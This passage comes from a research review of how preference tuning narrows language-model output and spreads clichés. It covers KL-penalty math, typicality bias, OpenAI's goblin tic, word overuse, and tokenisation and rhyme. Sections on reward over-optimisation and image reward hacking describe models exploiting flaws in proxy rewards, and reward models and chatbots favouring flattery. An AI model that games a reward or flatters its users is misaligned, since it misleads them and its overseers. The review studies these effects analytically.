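The penalty's role is also in dispute. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. That fits the formula, because as β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but an answer at odds of 1 to 10⁴³ also meets that standard and will never appear in practice.

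These arguments describe the end point of training, but real optimisers may also narrow the distribution on the way there. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. In that model, if one correct solution starts out even slightly more likely than the others, it ends up with all the probability, although every correct solution earns the same reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy would keep the correct solutions in their original proportions.

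### Preference collapse

When people disagree, the formula can turn a slight majority preference into a large majority of the model's outputs. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Suppose that 51% of raters prefer one drink suggestion and 49% another, which gives a reward difference of 0.04. With no penalty, the best strategy is to suggest the majority's drink every time. With β = 0.02 and a reference model that favoured neither drink, the best strategy is to suggest the majority's drink 88% of the time.

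The penalty can also introduce a distortion. If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time, then even at β = 1 the ideal tuned model suggests it about 90% of the time, though the raters were almost evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues stress that none of this depends on a faulty reward model, since the minority preference disappears even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Earlier explanations had blamed reward models that overfitted a limited number of comparisons or combined many people's tastes into one score. Stopping the training early reduces the loss of minority preferences but doesn't eliminate it, because the training target itself is skewed.

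Their solution replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This makes the target distribution proportional to exp(*r*), which reproduces the 51 to 49 split. In practice, they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language. The tuned models' divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Whether a model should match preferences in this way is debatable. A rater who votes for coffee is not asking the model to choose tea 49% of the time. If 90% of raters prefer a correct answer and 10% mistakenly prefer a wrong one, a model that matched them would give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Matching makes most sense when someone needs to know how preferences are split. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to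 know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a specific source for these reward differences that would affect almost every preference data set. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. Raters who share this tendency will prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper calls this preference typicality bias.

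They model it by assuming that the measured reward is the true quality plus α ln *q*(*y*), where *q* is the base model's probability for the answer and stands in for how conventional it is. Putting this into the target formula adds a factor exp(α ln *q*(*y*)/β), which is the same as *q*(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The target becomes

*t*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β).

Tuning therefore raises the reference probabilities of answers of equal true quality to a power greater than 1 and rescales them. If α is twice β, the power is 3. For three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of outputs drops from 2.8 to 1.9.

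To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

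Whether the raters were biased is less certain. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect the raters' good judgement rather than bias.

The units also differ, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.00285 for the whole answer. If the rewards were on the same scale, β = 0.05 would give a power of 1.06, and a power as high as 3.9 would require a β near 0.001. A power of 1.06 still affects long answers. If each token of one answer is about 10% more probable than those of its rival, the bias alone triples the odds. But the estimates of α do not establish an effect as strong as cubing the probabilities.

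Unlike overfitting, typicality bias would not shrink with more data. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the bias comes from the raters and a larger sample of their judgements contains just as much of it. The bias makes the reference model's most likely outputs more dominant, so it could turn a common name for a hero into a near-universal one. It cannot by itself make a rare phrase more likely than common alternatives, which would require answers with that phrase to score higher for some other reason.

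### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has sharpened the distribution of answers to each prompt, the model may still contain the original variety, and a different kind of prompt might elicit it. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model told to "tell me a joke about coffee" will most typically give the most typical coffee joke, but when asked for a range of jokes it will most typically give a set resembling the range in its pretraining data. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five answers and their probabilities.

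Under ordinary prompting, all three printed examples of a story beginning "Without a goodbye," continue with "Elara vanished" and mention a cold side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. On a set of poem prompts, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 45.4% for diversity of meaning. Tulu-3, which other developers had built from that model, scored 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Verbalized sampling raised its score to around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, direct prompting kept producing California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities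 that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down came close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus.

It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Human judges rated the variety of the output on a scale from 1 to 4, and simply asking for a list achieved most of the improvement for jokes, though not for poems or stories:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
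| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many valid answers and found it no better than a plain request for all of them. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid answers after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

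Either way, the recovery shows that tuning had not erased the alternatives, which counts against any explanation in which the model has lost them. It is weaker support for typicality bias, because a model that had learnt from single demonstrations to give one fixed reply to each request would also give more varied replies when asked for five. Earlier items in a list are also part of the model's input, so it can avoid repeating them.

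### How DPO reaches a similar result

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. It rearranges the target formula to express the reward as β ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) plus a constant, then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry rule. The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the rule assigns to the raters' choice. If the comparisons cover all the answers and the model can match the target, DPO and RLHF produce the same distribution, including the effect of any typicality bias in the comparisons.

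The loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 0.10, with β = 0.1, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.001. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.50. The probability lost by the pair goes to other answers, which raters may never have compared.

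This can narrow the output if raters tend to reject unusual answers. In the earlier example, if training cuts the least common answer from 0.2 to 0.02 and the other two, at 0.5 and 0.3, share the freed probability in proportion to their size, they rise to about 0.61 and 0.37. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.1, even though training has not favoured either of those two over the other.

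The KL penalty also constrains DPO less than it seems to. If each pair of answers has only one label, the data doesn't show that raters might have been split 51 to 49. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Developers limit the damage by stopping training early, but then the variety of the model's output depends on when they stop.

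### The early controlled comparison

The formulas describe an ideal end point, so they need checking against trained models. After the text-davinci-002 episode, the evidence for collapse under RLHF was largely anecdotal. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained that version further with RLHF at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each model, for 500 posts, at a temperature of 1.

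After RLHF, the model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often one output contradicts another, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which Kirk and colleagues present as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input. To see whether the reward model was responsible, they used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as before, or more so. This suggests that the sameness comes from the optimisation and not merely from the raters' taste.

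Two of their results fit the theory poorly. They found no meaningful difference in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions, although they suspected that their measures work badly on long answers. When they raised the KL penalty, the summaries of a given post became less varied. According to the formula, a stronger penalty should bring the tuned model closer to the supervised one, which was more varied. Training may have stopped well short of the ideal solution, in which case the formula would not reliably predict the effect of moderate changes in β.

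Kirk and colleagues used the supervised model as their varied baseline, but later experiments by Springer and colleagues and by Klypa and Cherednichenko showed that supervised fine-tuning also narrows output, so some diversity had been lost before the comparison by Kirk and colleagues began. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of finished outputs and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Kirk and colleagues also did not establish why RLHF reduces diversity so much. The work on targets and typicality bias offers possible explanations, but neither has been shown to account for the size of the drop they measured.

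### When one answer is enough

Defenders of preference tuning can reply that concentration is often the goal. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol or the correct dose of a medicine wants the best answer every time, and a model that varied its reply in proportion to what people write online would serve them worse. Kirk and colleagues' results support this defence. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, preferred the RLHF models' answers to the supervised models' on both tasks, and the RLHF models performed best on the instructions least like those in training. They recommend RLHF for chatbots, whose users make varied requests, and suggest supervised fine-tuning for work that needs variety, such as writing stories or searching for a model's weaknesses.

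The defence is weaker for requests with many good answers. If a thousand people each ask for a bedtime story, each may be happy with one about a lighthouse keeper, and only someone who reads several of the stories will notice a problem. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in human writing, where AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

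A narrow range of answers also causes problems when someone uses a model's answers as a collection, even if each one might be good on its own. Zhang and colleagues had models generate 1,000 competition maths problems and trained smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from the most successful form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

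Even where only one answer is correct, the defence applies only to the content. A chatbot can give everyone the same boiling point but word the answer differently each time. But preference tuning works on whole answers, so when it makes the right fact more likely, it also favours the phrasing that came with it.

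## How rewards for style make particular phrases and looks common

Preference tuning can make a cliché common without making the rest of the output less varied. Developers reward a general trait such as playfulness, confidence or polish. If a phrase happens to occur more often in answers with that trait, training makes it more common too. The answers may still differ in subject, argument and structure, because a stock metaphor or sentence pattern fits into almost any of them.

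Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are playful, and 5% of the playful answers mention a goblin, compared with 0.1% of the others. Goblins then appear in about 0.6% of all answers. If the reward model scores playful answers 0.3 higher and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of a playful answer by about 20. Playful answers rise to 69% of the total and goblins to 3.5%, although the reward doesn't depend on goblins. Rewarding playfulness alone can't raise goblins above 5%, their share among playful answers. But a reward model may learn to treat the word as a sign of playfulness. If mentioning a goblin adds another 0.2 to a playful answer's score, 21% of all answers will mention one.

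### OpenAI's goblins

The example simplifies a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

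The company was not especially worried until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. This time it found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The instructions probably account for part of the difference, as OpenAI acknowledges.

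To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets examined. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, but the outputs with these words may also have been livelier in other ways that the reward favoured.

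OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet over the course of training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with or without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other prompts. It adds that supervised fine-tuning can reinforce such a habit, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as demonstrations. If those outputs contain goblins, the next round of training teaches the word directly. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

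OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. The habit therefore did not depend on users choosing Nerdy. It is unclear whether the fine-tuning data alone sustained it, because OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's training still used the old reward.

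Outsiders cannot check much of this account. OpenAI gives percentage increases without the underlying rates, so a rise of 175% could mean an increase from 2 to 5.5 mentions per million answers. It has not published the reward, the number of data sets in the audit or the typical difference in score. It also does not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, which would test the cause directly. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that personality had produced most of them, so retiring it would have reduced the total regardless of what happened in training. The account is still unusually valuable because it draws on training outputs and reward scores that companies rarely disclose.

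### Overused words and human raters

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigate whether ordinary human feedback has a similar effect on vocabulary. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 and had two versions of a small Llama model, the base model and the tuned assistant, continue each one from its midpoint. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the assistant's, while the verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

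The comparison shows that tuning changed the model's vocabulary, but Llama's tuning included supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. To test human preferences separately, Juzek and Ward generated many abstracts from the same keywords and selected 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair were about the same length, but one contained many of the words that tuning had made more common and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more of these words.

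A preference that small could have a large effect, since at β = 0.05 it would multiply the odds by nearly seven. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the ratings as independent, though each person rated several pairs and each pair received over a hundred ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for this and report that its estimate of 52.4% is highly significant, but they tested whether the share differs from zero, not whether it differs from 50%. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, so the raters may have had no preference.

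The experiment also provides little evidence about "delve", the best-known example. Readers had begun to dislike "delve" and 20 other notorious words, so Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained any of them. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs, possibly because "nuanced" had acquired the same reputation. If so, a word can lose its appeal once raters recognise it as a chatbot's, but a model trained on preferences collected earlier would still be rewarded for using it.

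### What reward models overvalue

Developers usually train on the scores of a reward model, which may score a trait more highly than people would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each trait, a language model rewrote 100 answers to add more of it, then rewrote those versions to remove it. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that both versions in each comparison had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots.

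Across the five traits, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness and lowest, at about 15%, for lists, which people also liked. The chatbots chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

The comparisons used to train the reward models may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in real answers, so a person who prefers the expert answer will often choose the one with more jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon and tried to keep everything else the same, people liked the result much less than the reward models did. The reward models had apparently learnt to reward jargon itself, as in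 the invented example where the word "goblin" became a sign of playfulness.

They then trained reward models on extra comparisons that marked the version with the exaggerated trait as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' general accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed about the same.

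### The reward for "not X but Y"

Two studies examined how AI evaluators score contrasts such as "not X but Y". Peng and colleagues reordered Mandarin answers from "not X but Y" to "Y, not X" without changing their content. Where the contrast was unneeded, three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68–77% of the cases that were not ties. A fourth leaned the same way, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, tended to choose answers with an unneeded contrast over versions with the rejected half ("not X") deleted. Its preference was almost as strong when the context called for the contrast. It found the logic of one sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi slightly odd but still chose it because it read "smoothly and passionately".

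Zamaraeva and colleagues studied "rather than" in four public sets of preference data. At equal length, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen in the two sets rated by people. The odds were 9% higher in one set rated by an AI model and no higher in the other. They also gave four reward models sentences from research papers with the "rather than" clause intact, deleted or replaced by a neutral clause of the same length. Compared with deletion, the neutral clause raised scores by 54% to 70% as much as the original clause did, so these models were mostly rewarding extra text. All four still scored the original highest on average. But the models belong to one family, and testing one replacement per sentence cannot fully separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the clause's content.

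These phrases may be rewarded because they make an answer seem honest. One of the preference sets contains answers from models given randomly assigned instructions, some asking for honesty and others for helpfulness. The honesty instructions raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and lowered the odds of the more emphatic "not only X but Y" by 32%. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that an answer seems careful when it names a stronger claim and declines to make it. This is still a conjecture, and a mild reward is evidently not enough by itself to make a phrase common, since an open model tuned on one of these preference sets rarely used "rather than" in the papers it wrote.

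The frame's appeal also depends on the genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) treats it as a form of epanorthosis, the classical figure in which speakers correct themselves for effect. He compared how often "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y" appear in texts by three Claude models and in human writing. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Genre | Human writing | Claude models |
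|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Journalism | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Academic abstracts | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Fiction | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Informal questions and answers | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Argument | 1.72 | 2.20 |
| Oratory | 1.49 | 3.35 |

The models used the figure more than twice as often as people in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant at the usual level, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches, essays and fiction date from the early twentieth century or earlier, so changes in fashion may explain some of the gaps. The counting method may also hide some of the models' overuse. In a check of its Italian version, 82% of the matches in model text were real examples, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version has the same fault,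 the human rates in the table are too high.

Boggia blames promotional writing in the training data and raters who like confident phrasing. He did not compare base models with tuned ones, so he could not test this explanation with his counts. A reward for persuasive writing would be consistent with the excess in speeches, but if raters liked the frame in general, that would not explain why the models used it so little in informal answers.

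His attempts to reduce the figure, all in Italian, worked better. A one-line instruction to avoid it lowered the Claude models' rate from 3.96 to 1.09 in speeches and from 5.69 to 1.72 in essays, close to the human rates of about 1.4 and 1.2. Choosing the best of six drafts cut the average across genres from 5.99 to 2.09, and asking for a rewrite removed the figure altogether.

Training gave mixed results. DPO on 570 pairs raised the average rate from 6.03 to 6.89, although the model had learnt to rank the training pairs correctly. This looks like ordinary overfitting, since what the model learnt did not carry over to new prompts. Supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 797 plainly written answers lowered its rate from 7.54 to 0.17, well below the human level. Boggia stored this change in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that he could turn up or down. At three-quarters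 strength, the rate in essays was 1.23, about the same as in human essays, but the figure had disappeared from speeches. The trials were small and used different training sets, and Boggia checked only informally that the content had survived.

### Shared clichés and targeted removal

If clichés come from particular rewards and training sets, models that share a training history should also share clichés. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared word and phrase frequencies in human text with those in 2,000 pieces of creative writing generated by each model they studied. The overused phrases were similar within model families and differed between them. This agrees with the goblin case, where a habit passed from one OpenAI model to the next. But models in a family also share pretraining data and token vocabularies, so the pattern can't show that the reward is the cause.

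The degree of overuse varied widely. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the output of Google's Gemma-3-12B as in human text, while the frame "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as frequent in some models. The Elara figure is so large partly because the name hardly occurs in the general word counts used for comparison. A sentence frame that is already common in human writing cannot reach such a ratio, though readers may notice it more.

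Paech and colleagues remove clichés in two ways. The first is a sampler that checks the text as the model generates it. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This suppressed all the banned phrases but could slow generation by as much as 96%, so they also used the sampler's corrections to train the model itself. If the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara", the training example marks the first token of "Elara" as rejected and lists several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the scores of the alternatives until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, and penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

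On Gemma-3-12B, this method removed 83–92% of the banned phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same pairs removed 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Forbidding the first token of each of 8,000 phrases lowered quality to 28, because it also blocked harmless words that begin with the same tokens. GPT-5 scored the quality, and it may have stylistic biases of its own.

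The result shows that Gemma had reasonable alternatives where it used clichés. Vocabulary within each text stayed about as varied as before, at 95–102% of the original level. A developer can therefore cut particular clichés sharply with little effect on other measures. But Paech and colleagues measured suppression on a fixed list, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues' experience with banned names suggests that new clichés could replace the old ones.

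### Rewards for attractive pictures

Developers of image generators use two kinds of model to judge appearance. An aesthetic scorer predicts how highly people would rate a picture's looks, usually from the picture alone. A preference model learns from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt, so its score can also reflect whether a picture shows what the user asked for. Either model's score can serve as the reward when developers tune a generator.

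Developers also use aesthetic scorers to choose training pictures, which can create a house style before any preference tuning. Suppose a quarter of the portraits in a collection have blurred backgrounds, and a scorer accepts 30% of these portraits but only 10% of the rest. Blurred backgrounds will then appear in half the selected portraits, and a model that learns the set accurately will blur the background in half the portraits it generates.

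Krea's developers gave this kind of explanation for the "AI look" when they released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs in 2025. They reported that a widely used aesthetic scorer from the research group LAION gave higher scores to pictures that were bright or had women, blurred backgrounds or soft textures, and argued that using it to choose training data gives the model the same biases. To avoid this, they started from an early version of FLUX without the usual finish and tuned it on pictures and preferences that matched their own taste. Their explanation fits the symptoms well, but they were promoting a product and did not isolate the scorer's effect in a controlled experiment. Tuning the model to their own taste might also produce a different look that users come to recognise.

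Later studies describe the effects of training directly on such scores. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In its main example, a picture optimised for one of these models scored highly but left out details specified in the prompt. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), long training led an image model to add unrequested people and to drift towards an anime style when the prompt did not ask for a photograph. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that pictures with visible flaws could still score highly under many rewards, and that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem.

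These outcomes differ in style. Sharp detail is nearly the opposite of the soft, waxy finish that users complain about, and anime is far from both. If rewards cause the familiar style, that style should depend on which reward is used. A fair test would be to train the same base model separately on several rewards and compare the results.

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) shows that the problem can arise without training the image model. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly adjusted only the noise from which the model started, so that the finished picture would get a higher aesthetic score. The score rose steadily while two other measures of quality and fit to the prompt fell. Overfitting by the model cannot explain this decline, because its weights did not change. The adjustments produced pictures that the aesthetic scorer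 overrated. However, the other two measures are also reward models, so people might have judged some of the pictures differently.

### Overfitting to a proxy

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a specific flaw in the reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in images as a rise in the reward while people judge the pictures to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. It happens because the reward is a measurable proxy for what people want. Raising the reward usually improves the output at first, but later gains come increasingly from the proxy's errors.

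In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they instead generated a growing number of answers and picked the one the small model scored highest, the large model's score roughly followed *d*(*a* − *bd*). Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes a similar pattern in images, where the training reward and a separate preference score rose together until the separate score stalled or declined.

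The curve resembles the one for ordinary overfitting because in both cases the quantity being optimised stops tracking the one that matters. Here, though, the gap is between a score and the judgement it stands for, and it can be just as wide on new prompts as on old ones. Training the model on many more prompts would not close the gap if the reward model still scored jargon too highly.

Ordinary overfitting can occur inside the reward model, which learns from a limited number of comparisons and may pick up chance associations between a word and the preferred answers. More comparisons reduce these errors, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data remained more reliable under optimisation. More of the same comparisons would not remove typicality bias, or a real association such as the one between jargon and expertise. Correcting those requires different comparisons,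 such as those in which Bharadwaj and colleagues marked the exaggerated answer as worse.

A cliché can spread even when the reward model predicts every human choice correctly, because raters who compare two answers to one prompt cannot see that a phrase recurs across hundreds of others. Checking the reward model against new comparisons of the same kind will not reveal the problem. To account for repetition, developers would need to have raters compare collections of answers, or make the reward depend on how often the model uses the phrase elsewhere.

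## Lower-level causes in text: tokens, chat templates and sampling

Training data and rewards can explain why a model favours one phrase over another. Possible lower-level causes include how software splits text into tokens, the markers around a prompt, the first words of an answer, random sampling, and the numbers inside the network. If a model calls 90% of its heroines Elara, a full explanation has to cover why one name appears so often and why that name is Elara rather than Nadia. Most of the lower-level causes could explain only the frequency.

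### Tokens and rhyme

Most developers build the token vocabulary with byte pair encoding (BPE), which merges letter sequences that often occur together until common words become single tokens. The network receives each token as an arbitrary number, with no letters or sounds attached. A model can't tell from the numbers that "night" and "kite" rhyme, so it has to learn this from how people use the words.

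In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, on his website, Gwern Branwen uses this fact to explain one of the oldest chatbot clichés, the cheerful rhyming poem in four-line stanzas. He thinks it probably comes from BPE interacting with RLHF, raters' biases, or both. Most raters can tell at a glance whether a poem rhymes, but few feel able to judge free verse, so rhyming poems win more comparisons. The reward model also works with tokens, so it can recognise only the rhymes it has memorised. A model tuned on its scores does best with familiar rhymes in a regular form, where it rarely makes a mistake, even if the user wanted another kind of poem.

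In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), Walsh, Preus and Gronski compared about 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 3,700 from two poetry organisations. The models' poems were much more uniform and leaned strongly towards rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and words such as "heart", "echo" and "whisper". For *Bits of Grass* (2023), researchers asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. Most of the poems were in rhymed four-line stanzas, and the chat models usually kept writing this way even after the researchers pointed out the problem.

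*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) tested whether tokenization obscures how words sound. The researchers trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to distinguish 200 pairs of words that rhyme despite different spellings from 200 pairs that don't rhyme. Guessing would score 50%. They then put slashes between the letters, so that the models processed each letter separately instead of in the usual tokens. At the best layer, this raised accuracy from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% for Llama 3.1. ByT5, a small model that reads raw bytes, reached 81% without slashes.

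So word-piece tokens weaken a model's ability to recognize rhymes, but 80% on deliberately awkward pairs shows that much of that ability remains. The slashes also lengthen the input and give the network more steps of computation, which may account for part of the gain.

Later models still recognise rhyme poorly. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), three language models marked the rhymes in poems in seven languages, and all did far worse than a specialised rhyme-finding program in every language. They sometimes marked a common rhyme scheme in a poem that had a rarer one. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 identified at most 53.8% of rhymes correctly in a Greek test, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 16.2%. Branwen's argument would predict that models can write fluent rhyming verse but struggle to recognise rhymes.

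Nobody has tested the part about rewards. A test would tune two models on the same comparisons of poems, identical except that one uses ordinary tokens and the other single characters, and count how often each writes in rhyming stanzas. The closest evidence is a small comparison in *ByGPT5* (2022), where an automatic scorer rated a character-level poetry model better than early ChatGPT at following the requested rhyme scheme in 85% of pairs. But that model was built for poetry, so its advantage may not have come from working with characters.

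Tokens cannot be the whole cause of any habit that appears only after tuning, because a base model and the assistant built from it normally share a vocabulary. When Juzek and Ward found "nuanced" far more often in the tuned Llama's text than in the base model's, the tokens were the same in both. At most, the tokens determine which habits a reward can produce. That could explain the form of AI poems and perhaps their stock rhymes, but not clichés that don't depend on sound, such as repeated titles. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found 1,219 poems titled "The Weight of Light" by 11 different models.

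### The chat template as a trigger

During tuning, the same marker tokens surround every example conversation, so a model may learn to use them as a cue for the narrow style of those examples.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sent the same requests to five tuned models in several formats, including the full chat template and the bare instruction, and sampled at a temperature of 1. For questions and stories, they took ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. For open requests such as "recommend a book", they took 1,024 answers and computed the entropy of the titles or topics. The table gives their scores for one of the short-story tasks and for book recommendations. Higher scores mean more variety.

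| Model | Stories, full template | Stories, bare instruction | Books, full template | Books, bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.49 | 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.30 | 4.09 |
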